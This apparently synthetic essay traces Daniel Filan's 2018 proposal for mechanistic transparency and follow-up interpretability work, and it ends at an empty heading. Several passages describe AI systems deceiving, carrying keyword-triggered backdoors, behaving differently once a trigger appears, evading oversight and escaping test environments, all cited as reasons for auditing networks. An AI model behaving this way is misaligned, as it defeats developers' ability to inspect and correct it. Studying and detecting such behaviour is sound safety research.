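# Daniel Filan's 2018 Case for Mechanistic Transparency in Machine Learning

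## Interpretability in 2018 and where the post came from

Daniel Filan, then a doctoral student at UC Berkeley, used the term "mechanistic transparency" in a short blog post of July 2018, "Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning". The term means knowing the algorithm that a trained neural network implements, in a form its developers can read without running it. Filan wanted researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, to build tools that turn a network into something like pseudocode, the informal notation programmers use to describe a procedure. The proposal is part of the early history of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks. It also met two doubts that have persisted in the field: whether anyone can make a capable network readable at all, and whether doing so takes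 too many resources or is the wrong way to check a system for safety.

### Neural networks and their weights

A neural network performs a long series of simple arithmetic operations, using units called neurons that are arranged in layers. In an image classifier, the first layer receives the pixel values. Each neuron in a later layer multiplies each output it receives from the previous layer by that connection's weight, then adds up the products. In a common design, a neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ outputs max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where b is a constant specific to that neuron. The last layer gives a score for each possible label, such as "beagle" or "fire engine".

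Developers start with random weights, run the network on many examples, and let an optimisation procedure, rather than a programmer, adjust each weight in whichever direction reduces the error. Eventually the network labels pictures well, even though nobody has written down how to tell a beagle from a fire engine. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, a paper in the philosophy of science, attributes the opacity of these systems to the combination of their complex internal organisation and the fact that a machine learned it.

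The developers have every weight and can copy and run the network as they please, but they don't know what the weights are for. A weight of 0.3 between two neurons means very little until someone knows what each neuron responds to, and a large network has millions or billions of weights. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher who worked at Google Brain and later at OpenAI and Anthropic, compares the weights to a program binary and the network's architecture to the machine that runs it. A binary is the string of machine instructions that a compiler produces from source code, and a person can run it without knowing how it works. The comparison is imperfect because a network never had source code, so there may be no tidy original for a reverse engineer to recover.

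### Interpretability methods around 2018

In the late 2010s, most machine-learning researchers thought first of image classification, and interpretability research had the same focus. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field and its vocabulary, describes gradient-based saliency as the dominant method in computer vision. The researcher takes an image and a label, say "dog", and computes the derivative of the "dog" score with respect to each pixel, which is how much the score would move if that pixel changed slightly. Colouring each pixel by the size of its derivative gives a heat map, called a saliency map, which might show that the score depended on the dog's ears rather than the grass.

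A saliency map can help catch a classifier that relies on the grass. But the map covers only one decision, and it marks part of the input without describing any step of the computation. Two networks could process the ears quite differently and still produce maps that highlight the same pixels. Saphra and Wiegreffe also list papers from 2016 onwards that cast doubt on whether saliency methods reliably show even which inputs matter.

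In feature visualisation, the researcher picks a neuron and searches for an image that excites it as strongly as possible, usually by starting with noise and adjusting the pixels step by step. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a post on Google's research blog, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) trace this work from the psychedelic pictures of DeepDream in 2015 to results from 2017 that showed what individual neurons in a network do.

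The blog post announced a longer article with the same title in the online journal *Distill*, and Filan cites that article. Olah, Arvind Satyanarayan and five colleagues wrote *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) because they were dissatisfied that researchers normally studied interpretability techniques in isolation. They combined several techniques, including matrix factorisation, in interactive displays. The activity of a layer forms a large table with a column for each neuron. Factorisation approximates that table as the product of two much smaller ones, which reduces hundreds of columns to a few groups of neurons that tend to fire together. Filan thought those groups might be used to build the named steps of his pseudocode, and that feature visualisation was a way to explain a step once someone had found it.

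None of this showed how the parts of a network work together. A visualisation may suggest that a neuron responds to floppy ears, but it does not show which earlier neurons feed into it, through which weights, or what later layers do with its output. Filan later made this complaint himself in a comment on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), an essay by Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who posts as evhub. Filan agreed that good image classifiers seem to use concepts close to human ones, but said it is hard to reason about those concepts with confidence without knowing how the network constructs them. He added that a wide enough search for images that activate a neuron turns up pictures that look like nothing at all, and he took this as a sign that researchers did not really know what the neurons represented.

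Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that researchers in natural language processing had also been looking inside networks since at least 2016. They studied single neurons and trained probes, which are small classifiers that test whether some piece of information, such as a word's part of speech, can be recovered from a layer's activity. Their first workshop on the topic, BlackBoxNLP, met in 2018. Probes are limited too, because information can be present in a layer without the network using it.

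### The post and its date

Filan worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at Berkeley, whose own record of the post has misled people about when it appeared. CHAI's two-sentence notice, *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning* (2018), is dated 10 June 2018 and lists the AI Alignment Forum as the place of publication. That forum did not exist in June; the EA Forum's entry on it dates the announcement of its beta version to 10 July 2018.

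GreaterWrong, an alternative front end to the discussion site LessWrong, lists Filan's post at 00:34 UTC on 11 July, which was late afternoon on 10 July in California and about four hours after the new forum was announced. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* (Pace, 2019) also includes it among 28 posts that participants in a summer fellows programme wrote on 10 July, a day the organisers had set aside for blogging. CHAI (2018) separately places Filan at that programme from 27 June to 14 July. The right date is therefore 10 July 2018, and the notice most likely has the wrong month.

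Filan wrote the post in a day, setting down ideas he had been thinking about, and it reported no experiments. This limits how much can be read into its exact wording.

### The Circuits articles

The experiments came from Olah's group, which by then was at OpenAI. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues opened the "Circuits" series in *Distill* with *Zoom In*, published on 10 March 2020. They proposed studying individual neurons and even individual weights, much as a biologist studies cells, whereas most interpretability work sought a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour. They mainly studied InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons.

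They made three claims and labelled all three speculative. The first is that networks consist of features, which are neurons or weighted combinations of neurons in a layer that respond to something a person can name. The second is that the weights between features form circuits, small connected parts of the network that carry out identifiable computations. The third, universality, is that similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

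The curve detectors are the best-worked example from Olah and colleagues. One early layer of InceptionV1 contains a family of neurons that respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels, each responding to a different orientation, so that together they cover the full circle. Each takes input from cruder curve detectors in earlier layers. The weights that link a crude detector to a full one in the same orientation form a small grid, and the positive weights in the grid lie along a curve. Detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights at the same points. Olah and colleagues read the neuron's algorithm from these weights. It checks each point along an arc for a short piece of curve running in the right direction, and counts pieces running the other way as evidence against the curve.

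The evidence for the curve detectors is strong. Olah and colleagues give seven separate arguments, among them the neurons' responses to synthetic curves and the fact that later neurons for circles and spirals use the detectors as one would expect. In the most telling test, the weights were set by hand to follow the supposed algorithm, and the result behaved largely like the original. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) went further in *Curve Circuits*, building an artificial network from scratch around the ideas they had extracted. This work still covered only one family of neurons in one vision model, and Olah and colleagues acknowledged in the 2020 article that they did not understand the role of many smaller weights. Their evidence for universality was anecdotal, mostly that curve detectors and a few other simple features kept reappearing in other vision networks.

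Olah and colleagues also found a difficulty for any plan to write a network out in named steps. Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider one at a time. The network also had a clean car detector in one layer but spread the car signal over neurons that mainly detect dogs in the next. They call this superposition and suspect that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons.

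### Who first said "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe credit Olah with coining "mechanistic interpretability" and place its first public use in the Circuits series, which ran from March 2020 to April 2021. They report that Olah has confirmed more than once that he wanted a name to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps. The opening article of the series does not contain the term. The line they quote from it, about understanding the "mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights", is from the note on author contributions and describes work that Olah began in 2018.

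Filan published the term "mechanistic transparency" twenty months before the Circuits series began, using "mechanistic" in very nearly the sense it later acquired. But in January 2023 he added a note to the top of his post saying it had come to his attention that Olah had probably influenced it, through conversations about how ordinary interpretability differs from "the type called 'mechanistic'" and through early experiments that grew into the Circuits articles. He apologised for not having said so earlier.

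The note almost rules out the possibility that Filan thought of the idea and Olah's group carried it out. But it is a hedged recollection from four and a half years later, and it does not establish which of the two men first used the word in conversation, or how much of the pseudocode proposal was Filan's own. The contributions note in *Zoom In* gives only the year Olah's work started, so it does not show whether the experiments or the post came first. Olah and colleagues thank Filan there, among many others, for support and comments, so the exchange seems to have gone both ways.

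The idea is older than either man's phrase. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that language researchers were calling a network's internal algorithms "mechanisms" by 2018, and they trace Olah's comparisons between networks and code back to 2015. In a reply to evhub's essay, Olah credited whatever was new in his views to a loose community around *Distill*. Filan's post is best read as an early written statement of an aim that people he talked to were already discussing.

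### Binaries and pseudocode

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company that several of the Circuits researchers had joined, gave the first explicit definition of the field in 2021. They were by then studying transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, and they likened their work to a programmer's attempt to "reverse engineer complicated binaries into human-readable source code". Neel Nanda, who had worked with Olah at Anthropic, used the same analogy in 2023 when Filan asked him to define mechanistic interpretability on AXRP, the podcast that Filan hosts.

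Source code and pseudocode are similar, and both definitions call for the procedure itself, whereas a saliency map gives only the inputs that mattered. Filan's definition is stricter. Elhage and colleagues describe an activity, which can succeed in part. Nanda likewise told Filan that the core of the field is taking one finished model and understanding it, even if that takes a great deal of time and effort. Filan described tools whose output covers the whole network and is faithful to it, so that expanding every named step gives back the original or something irrelevantly different. Olah's group held a similar standard in 2019. In the discussion under evhub's essay, Gabriel Goh, a member of the group, offered a working definition of faithfulness: the readable version can replace the original network with no loss of accuracy. He said the group had no interest in mere approximations.

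Most of what the field went on to produce is more modest than that. One well-known result is the discovery of induction heads, components of language models that help to continue a repeated pattern. Given "ABABA", they find an earlier "A" and pick out the "B" that followed it, and the model then predicts another "B". Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this explains only one step of the process. It does not explain how the model recognises the repetition, or how it turns attention to an earlier "B" into the prediction that "B" comes next. Some researchers have since argued that the word "mechanistic" should be reserved for explanations that run all the way from input to output. Most of the field's early work would not meet that definition, which is the one closest to what Filan asked for in 2018.

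## What Filan proposed and why

Filan was looking for a project that would clearly help people build aligned AI and that he could make progress on himself. He settled on a tool to turn a trained network into pseudocode.

### How the tool would work

The pseudocode would use primitives, which are named steps such as "sort", "detect cats" or "argmax" (find the position of the largest number in a list). Each primitive would have its own pseudocode, made of smaller primitives. A developer could keep expanding primitives until reaching a part of the original network small enough for a person to work out its behaviour with pen and paper within an hour.

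That limit is demanding. *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) trained on algorithmic tasks as test cases for full understanding. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters (weights and similar adjustable numbers), yet ARC's researchers write that they don't think the field is close to fully understanding them. They mean "fully" in a strict sense, but networks of roughly this size would sit at the bottom of Filan's hierarchy.

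Filan allowed the tool to modify the network slightly to make it easier to analyse, as long as the network still performed about as well. If the pseudocode exactly describes the modified network, he thought developers should presumably deploy that version. If they deployed the original instead, they would be releasing a different system from the one they had checked.

A later forum post, *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, compares this approach with two alternatives. Developers could restrict themselves to algorithms simple enough to understand, which limits what their systems can do. They could also train a small readable model to imitate a large unreadable one. Filan's tool would instead extract the algorithm from the large model itself. An imitation is probably easier to produce, but it may agree with the original only on the kinds of input in its training data.

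### What makes the pseudocode useful

A description can easily be faithful to the original network but explain nothing about how it works. Filan's example is a 256-layer image classifier described as output = f2(f1(input)), where f1 is the first 128 layers and f2 is the other 128. He wanted pseudocode that shows the network using edge detectors to find floppy ears, spheres and textures, and then combining those to judge what the picture contains.

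Filan held that the pseudocode's primitives must be understandable and should divide the computation where it naturally divides. If the network applies one function in many places, the pseudocode should represent it as one function. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same small detector at every position in an image. Filan wanted the tool to recover that detector even if the network were written out with a separate weight for every connection. Ideally, developers would understand a primitive well enough to extract it and use it elsewhere for the same job.

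The methods Filan hoped to build on do not quite supply such primitives. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes several floppy-ear detectors in one classifier. They seem to respond to ears that differ in droopiness, length and surroundings, so the label "detect floppy ears" loses information. The article's groups of neurons are also each specific to one image, and the article warns against reusing them on others.

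A tool can also find real structure and mislabel it. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave the weights of small image classifiers to Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic language model. One classifier had been trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of vehicle and animal pictures. Claude noticed from the weights that the classifier's ten outputs split into a group of four and a group of six, which match the vehicles and the animals. When Ahmed renumbered the outputs, Claude found the two groups again but misidentified every pair of classes it interpreted, apparently because it relied on the usual order of the labels. It also mistook a highly accurate classifier of satellite images for one trained on animal photos. These were mostly single runs with one model, but they show how pseudocode could be readable and still mislead the developers.

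### An example with four neurons

A very small network, invented here and not taken from Filan's post, shows what knowing the algorithm adds to testing. Write relu(x) for max(0, x), the operation that each neuron applies to its weighted sum. The network takes two numbers, a and b, and has three neurons, whose outputs it combines as follows:

relu(a − b) + relu(b) − relu(−b)

The last two terms always sum to b. If b is positive, relu(b) is b and relu(−b) is zero. If b is negative, relu(b) is zero and relu(−b) is −b, so subtracting it gives b. The whole expression therefore simplifies to relu(a − b) + b, which equals a when a is larger and b otherwise, so the pseudocode is "return max(a, b)". Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum*, uses the same two identities to show that one layer of such neurons is enough to compute the maximum of two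 numbers.

With a = 5 and b = 3, the terms are 2 + 3 − 0, which correctly gives 5. With a = −4 and b = −1, they are 0 + 0 − 1, which correctly gives −1.

Now suppose that the network has a fourth neuron:

relu(a − b) + relu(b) − relu(−b) − 2·relu(a − 1000)

The new term is zero whenever a is 1000 or less, so a tester could try a billion pairs with a below 1000 and find no mistake. But with a = 1500 and b = 3, the network computes 1497 + 3 − 0 − 1000 and returns 500 instead of 1500.

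Someone who reads the weights will notice the fourth neuron without trying any input. It receives *a* with a weight of 1, has a constant of −1000, and feeds into the output with a weight of −2. The pseudocode is now "return max(*a*, *b*), minus twice the amount by which *a* exceeds 1000", and the tester can also use it to choose which inputs to try.

A careful tester might have tried large numbers anyway, but the inputs to an image classifier or a chatbot are far too varied to cover, so a tester has to guess where the trouble might be. The example also makes the weights unusually easy to read, since training does not normally produce four neurons with round-number weights.

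### Why compression might help

Filan expected help from research on compressing networks, partly because several mathematical theories connect compression with understanding. One idea he cited is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. A long string has a short program if it follows a pattern but not if it is random, so anyone who finds a much shorter description of a string has found some of its pattern.

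He also had more practical reasons. Sparsification removes connections that a network can do without. A network is modular to the degree that it divides into parts people can understand separately. Filan thought sparsification was related to greater modularity, and that modular networks would be easier to describe in pseudocode. Weight quantisation stores each weight less precisely, for instance with 8 bits instead of 32. Networks often keep working after this, which Filan took as a sign that the primitives fit together in a way that does not depend on tiny numerical details.

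This makes readable structure more plausible but does not guarantee it, since a compressed file is also short, yet people can't read it without unpacking it.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the link between understanding and short descriptions on a task much like the one above. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks use an attention step rather than the relu formula. This step determines how much each number contributes to the answer, giving each about 3.4 times the weight of the next smaller one. The network then copies the number with the most weight.

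Gross and colleagues used this knowledge to prove minimum accuracies. Running a network on all 16.8 million possible lists takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gives its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%. A proof that treats the network as three separate parts and checks each part exhaustively takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer, and guarantees 95.3% on average. Proofs that relied on more of the algorithm took as few as about 2²¹ operations, but one of the better ones guaranteed only 70%.

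This partly supports Filan's expectation, because the shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism and still covered every possible input. The weaker guarantees show how hard it is to achieve faithfulness. The networks contain small leftover terms that look like noise, and anyone writing a proof has to assume that these combine in the worst possible way. Filan allows differences that are "irrelevant", but someone has to show that they are irrelevant, even for a network that only compares four numbers.

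### The safety argument

Filan wanted developers to find and correct undesirable properties before a system could do harm. They could test it in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, but they would have to make sure the isolation works, which he expected to be laborious. With pseudocode, they could check whether the system fits their theory of what aligned AI looks like and look for any "deceive the human" subroutine. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) cite language models' recent escapes from their test environments as a reason for wanting such audits.

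Filan thought the proposal would help under most plans for building aligned AI. The exception he named was a world in which people build artificial general intelligence without anything like modern machine learning. He considered this unlikely, and hoped some of the lessons would transfer even then.

The argument depends on developers recognising deception when they read it. A single routine for lying would be easy to spot in good pseudocode, but a system might also mislead people through a combination of ordinary steps, such as predicting what a person will believe and choosing the reply that scores best. No line of its pseudocode would then be labelled as deception.

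Current tools can sometimes detect that a network has been tampered with without revealing what the tampering does. Goworek and colleagues trained a small language model to produce gibberish in response to a certain keyword, then asked GPT-6 Astra, a language model made by OpenAI, to distinguish it from a clean model by reading the weights as text. Astra succeeded in all ten runs when the harmful examples had been present throughout training, and in seven of ten when they came only at the end. It never found the keyword or described the behaviour. In the four-neuron example, this would be like detecting that the weights were odd without finding the threshold of 1000.

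### Tetris and irritation

Filan thought the approach might work on systems that act in the world, as well as on image classifiers. He found it hard to describe how he recognises a laptop by sight, but if he could take steps such as "there's a laptop there" for granted, it seemed much easier to describe how he plays Tetris or even Go. He therefore expected the tools to reveal the strategy of a Tetris-playing DQN (a type of network that learns games by trial and error) in terms of primitives such as "locate the T-shaped piece". Researchers would need feature visualisation to understand the primitives themselves.

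Work by Goworek and colleagues gives this idea some support for one unusual network, which plays a version of the video game Breakout. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each translated the network's weights into Python without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. Both also had the kind of structure Filan imagined, predicting where the ball will land and then moving the paddle there. But another run of Astra had written the weights directly from a plan, with only 815 of the 20,486 nonzero, so there was a tidy program to recover.

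Networks that had learned their games by ordinary training were harder to interpret. Without tools, Astra could reconstruct where objects appear on the board but mostly missed how the game works. For a Whac-A-Mole network, it found all nine holes but got the whacking action wrong. The strategy was harder to read than the objects, which is the reverse of what Filan expected. This is only weak evidence against him because the inputs were already a labelled grid, which removes most of the difficulty of recognising objects.

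Filan admitted that some non-visual primitives might also resist decomposition. His example was human irritation. He suggested that people often evade oversight because it frustrates them, without deliberately planning to. They can't easily explain the frustration by introspection, perhaps because it is as complicated as object recognition. A similar primitive might guide an AI system's behaviour. Developers could still use the pseudocode to locate it and see how the rest of the network uses it, and then design tests for it.

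He added that people may also find irritation hard to examine because they can benefit from not knowing their own motives. If so, the mechanism might be simpler than it seems. This is speculation about psychology, but even if it is wrong, a developer who knows where the opaque part is has less to test.

### The case in 2020

Filan extended the argument in a March 2020 post, "An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment". Most approaches he knew of were constructive, meaning they started with a blueprint for an aligned system and tried to develop it. He had no favourite blueprint. He wanted people to understand the systems that others build, and he hoped this understanding would keep dangerous ones from being deployed.

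Filan said little in the 2018 post about why testing would fall short, but he gave reasons in the later one. He assumed that developers train powerful systems on simulated situations that differ from the real world. For example, nobody can simulate everything the chief executive of Amazon might face. The system's own actions may also lead it into situations that were rare in training, and other people may learn to exploit it.

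Some differences are certain to exist. For example, nobody in 2020 knew the prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large published number, so no training run at that time could include them. Filan imagined a trained system that pursues some goal of its own and behaves differently once it sees the factors. The fourth neuron above is a crude version of this, with a threshold in place of the factors.

Filan therefore wanted what he called a zero-shot check, in which developers would determine before deployment whether a system has the cognitive ability to cause human extinction and whether it might try. He assumed that if the check were simple, developers would run it and hold back a system that failed. He was not mainly concerned with deliberate misuse of AI or with bad interactions between systems, though he thought the research could help with the interactions.

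Filan also said that the tools should use a trusted algorithm and should not rely on a machine-learning system unless someone has already made that system transparent and verified it. Ahmed's results show why this matters, since a language model that names the parts of a network can introduce its own errors. The tools only had to inform the developers, which Filan thought was easier than informing the public.

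Ideally, Filan wanted developers to regularise for transparency by adding a training penalty that favours readable networks. He cited papers suggesting that networks can perform well under tight constraints and that many different models perform about equally well, so some good ones might also be readable. He was already studying ways to make networks modular. *Weights to Code* (2026) describes a stricter approach, which extracts a program from a specially constrained transformer. With one layer and enough attention heads, this approach produced programs of 22 to 31 lines for three tasks. These programs are close to the output Filan wanted, but the constraint is built into the transformer's design and the tasks are very simple.

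### Recognising an agent before it acts

Readable pseudocode is of limited use to developers who do not know what to look for. Filan argued that transparency needs a theory of agents, including how to recognise beliefs and preferences inside a system and which structures lead to unwanted behaviour. Its definitions had to be structural, meaning that they refer to facts that are easy to obtain before running the system.

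Filan rejected a definition of an agent as something that people can usefully predict by assuming it pursues a goal, but cannot usefully predict mechanically. Orseau, McGill and Legg made this idea precise in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They compared two collections of models, one of goal-seekers and one of "devices" that simply map inputs to outputs, and gave each collection an initial probability of one half. If the observed behaviour has probability G under the goal-seeker models and D under the device models, the probability that the system is an agent is G / (G + D). They applied this method to a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured targets.

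Filan objected to two features of the formula. It needs observed behaviour, so it gives no useful answer about a system that has not yet acted, and its result depends on how plausible the observer finds each model at the start. He accepted, however, that some definitions based on beliefs can become structural if there is a way to work out what a rational observer would believe. His example was temperature, which physicists can define through entropy. He treated entropy as depending on an observer's knowledge, but a thermometer gives the same answer in almost every case.

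The definition Filan rejected does have an advantage. Orseau and colleagues point out that a mechanical description of AlphaGo's Go-playing network would consist mostly of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. Anyone using a structural definition would have to find something equally useful in the weights.

Filan listed several weaknesses in his proposal. He was not sure that neural networks can be made transparent at all, a doubt that the programmer Wei Dai had raised in practical terms in 2018. Extracting some of the necessary information might take an infeasible amount of computation. Terms such as "optimisation" and "belief" might have no satisfactory computational definition, and philosophers had not settled which physical systems carry out which computations. The approach also relies on future AI being fairly similar to current machine learning.

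Filan disagreed with one criticism, that developers could start with weak systems, scale up slowly and fix problems as they appear. He replied that there will always be a first time someone uses a system of a given power in a given domain, and that problems might grow suddenly at that point. He also doubted that people could rely on checking a system's reasoning during training, because it might reason differently in another environment. Commenters on the post discussed whether the check would be practical for any developer.

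## Can a capable network be made readable?

In a comment under Filan's post, Wei Dai doubted that a capable network could be made readable. He pointed out that writing new code is often easier than understanding someone else's, especially if the author was optimising for something other than readability. He gave the example of Crypto++, a cryptography library he wrote. Its compression code, adapted from another programmer's, had a bug he could not figure out, so he rewrote all of it. His version was less clever and easier to maintain, but significantly slower.

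A network trained only for capability is a more extreme case. Wei Dai guessed that translating a human-level system of this kind into pseudocode would produce so many modules, with so many interactions, that no team of people could understand them. He called the result "spaghetti code written by a superintelligence", where the superintelligence is the training process. Better tools would not solve the problem, because an accurate translation of a tangled computation would also be tangled.

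Wei Dai also did not expect much from training networks for both performance and readability. Finding out whether people understand something takes a lot of effort, and training requires calculating a score many times. Readable solutions tend to perform worse, too, as his own code did. He thought optimising for both would be a much harder machine-learning problem and might be impossible.

Filan replied that he hoped developers could regularise for some relatively simple quantity that leads to understandable networks. A computer could calculate this quantity at every training step, so nobody would have to judge readability during training. The proposal leaves open whether such a quantity exists and how much regularising for it would reduce performance.

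Wei Dai had suggested a more modest plan, in which developers build an AI system from separately trained modules and translate only the smaller ones that matter most for safety. Filan feared this would not work. A few large modules would each be hard to interpret. With small modules that did concrete tasks, developers might not know how to combine them into a general intelligence, or might need a huge number and risk cascading errors. He would have been satisfied with the small modules if someone could make them work.

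Another commenter distinguished finding a good way to split the network into parts from connecting those parts to meanings that people understand. The commenter thought the second task would be at least as hard as the first, and suggested that a person might have to guide the tool and label each part. Filan answered that smaller functions do less, so primitives should become clearer as a developer expands them. He also expected the parts of a well-trained network to do sensible things, since otherwise its outputs would not be sensible. The polysemantic neurons that Olah's group later found in InceptionV1, a well-trained network, count against that expectation.

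### What a faithful translation must preserve

Wei Dai returned to the subject in 2019, in the discussion under evhub's essay on Olah's views. Olah hoped to translate networks into code that people could understand, even if it was as long as the kernel of the Linux operating system. Wei Dai asked whether a "faithful" translation had to produce identical outputs or only capture the important elements. He did not see how identical outputs were possible, because a network computes with continuous quantities and ordinary code is discrete. He was also unsure whether a translation could capture just the important elements.

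Gabriel Goh replied that faithfulness is a matter of degree, since rounding in computer arithmetic makes identical outputs nearly impossible. His test allows no loss of accuracy, but it lets researchers round weights and delete any that make no difference. He added that people can understand numerical algorithms as well as discrete ones.

This test is weak because accuracy is an average over some set of inputs. In the four-neuron example above, deleting the fourth neuron doesn't reduce accuracy on a test set where *a* stays below 1000, even though that neuron is the one a safety check needs to find.

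Wei Dai also asked for an early trial, perhaps on a network of 100 neurons. Goh said his group was already making progress on a fairly sophisticated vision model. After the first Circuits articles appeared, Filan wrote in a review of the essay that the strongest argument against this kind of research was still that it might not be tractable. Olah's group had inspected weights and neurons by hand, and Filan did not expect that method to scale.

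### Filan's test: clusterability

Filan's own candidate for a simple quantity was clusterability, meaning how well neurons divide into groups with strong connections inside and weak connections between them. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a network as a graph, with neurons as points and connections as edges. The weight of an edge is the absolute value of the connection's weight. They scored a division into clusters X₁ to Xₖ by its normalised cut, or n-cut:

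n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

Here W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total weight of the edges that leave cluster Xᵢ. The volume, vol(Xᵢ), is the sum of the edge weights at every neuron in the cluster, so an edge inside the cluster counts twice. A low n-cut means the clusters are well separated.

Suppose a network has two clusters, each a pair of neurons joined by an edge of weight 5, and a single edge of weight 1 joins the clusters. Each cluster has a volume of 5 + 5 + 1 = 11, so the n-cut is 1/11 + 1/11 = 2/11, or about 0.18. If the edge between the clusters has a weight of 5 instead, each volume is 15 and the n-cut rises to 5/15 + 5/15 = 2/3. The n-cut divided by the number of clusters is the average share of a cluster's edge weight that leads outside it, which is 9% in the first case and 33% in the second.

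Filan and colleagues used a standard algorithm to split each network into 12 clusters. They then shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the network again, 50 times for most networks and 100 times for the largest. Shuffling keeps the weights but randomizes their arrangement, so if the original network scores better than the shuffled versions, the sizes of its weights alone don't account for its clusters. They also pruned many of the networks late in training, setting 90% of the weights to zero.

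The clearest results came from simple fully connected networks that classified small pictures of digits or clothes. With no extra regularisation, or with dropout (randomly switching neurons off during training), each of the 20 networks had a lower n-cut than all 50 of its shuffles, both before and after pruning. Networks trained on random images with random labels, which they could not learn, did not develop these clusters. The clusters therefore seem to come from learning something, not from the training procedure alone.

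Six large networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of its 100 shuffles, but the differences were small. VGG-16 had an n-cut of 7.80, against an average of 8.21 for its shuffles, so about 65% of a typical cluster's edge weight led outside the cluster, compared with 68% after shuffling. The figures for Inception-V3 were 24.2% and 24.5%. These networks are more clustered than chance would make them, but most are far from being separate modules that someone could read one at a time.

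Small convolutional networks did worse. After pruning, none of the 40 had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles. Before pruning, 13 did, and ten of those had been trained with L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights.

Filan and colleagues also tried to train for clusterability directly. The n-cut is awkward to optimise because it depends on a clustering algorithm, so they instead penalised three eigenvalues of a matrix built from the edge weights. The matrix's second-smallest eigenvalue is zero if the network falls into two unconnected parts, and small if only weak edges join them. For the two pairs of neurons above, it is 1/6 when the cross edge is 1 and 1/2 when the cross edge is 5. An eigenvalue normally has a derivative with respect to each weight, so training can reduce it.

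The calculation seemed to require a lot of computing power, largely because of a coding problem that the team noticed only when the paper was ready to publish. The team therefore tested the penalty on very small networks, with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, that classified digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. They trained ten networks with the penalty and ten without.

| Training | Average n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles | Networks below all 50 shuffles | Test accuracy |
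|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, before pruning | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Penalty, before pruning | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| No penalty, after pruning | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Penalty, after pruning | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

Filan and colleagues conclude that the penalty makes networks more clusterable with little loss of accuracy, but their results only partly support this. Before pruning, the penalty did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling the weights lowered the n-cut further, so the penalty had probably changed the sizes of the weights more than their arrangement. After pruning, the arrangement improved, but the error rate rose from 6.6% to 10.4%.

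Filan and colleagues had better results with another method that took less computation. They randomly assigned neurons to groups before training and strengthened the initial connections within each group. After pruning, fully connected networks trained to recognize digits had an n-cut of 5.75, compared with 9.20 for shuffled versions of the same networks, with no loss of accuracy. Neither method succeeded with convolutional networks, which were the standard design for vision.

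### Whether the clusters do recognisable jobs

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) looked for signs that a cluster does something a person could name, which a low n-cut does not show. They compared a cluster's neurons in one layer with 19 random groups of the same size from that layer. To measure importance, they disabled each group and recorded how much accuracy fell. To measure coherence, they checked whether one image could strongly excite the whole group, and whether disabling it reduced accuracy more on some classes than others.

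More of the groups were important than chance would predict, but the typical group often was not important. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of vehicle and animal pictures, disabling one of these groups did less damage on average than disabling a random one. The groups tended to respond to shared features of the image, but they almost never specialised in particular classes, such as dogs or trucks.

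Hod and colleagues say their method cannot identify what a group of neurons does or how groups relate to each other. It can help a researcher choose which neurons to examine, but the researcher still needs another way to connect those neurons to a meaning, which the commenter in 2018 considered the harder half of the problem.

Filan's doctoral dissertation, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024), includes both studies and adds a third. In it, he applied more standard interpretability tools to networks that predict the reward in CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps towards a coin. The networks had a low error on test data. Filan took a high-scoring move and adjusted its pixels step by step to raise the predicted reward. After 128 steps, the picture was mostly random-looking pixels and the network predicted a reward of 1,401. The network predicted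 9.8 for an edited picture in which he had only moved the character and the coin to the left.

Using these tools, Filan concluded that the networks did not adequately represent the features that matter and badly mispredicted reward on unfamiliar inputs. But he could not get a clear picture of what the networks were computing instead. In 2018, six years earlier, he had expected such tools to reveal the strategy of a network that played Tetris, a comparably simple game.

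### Weight-sparse transformers

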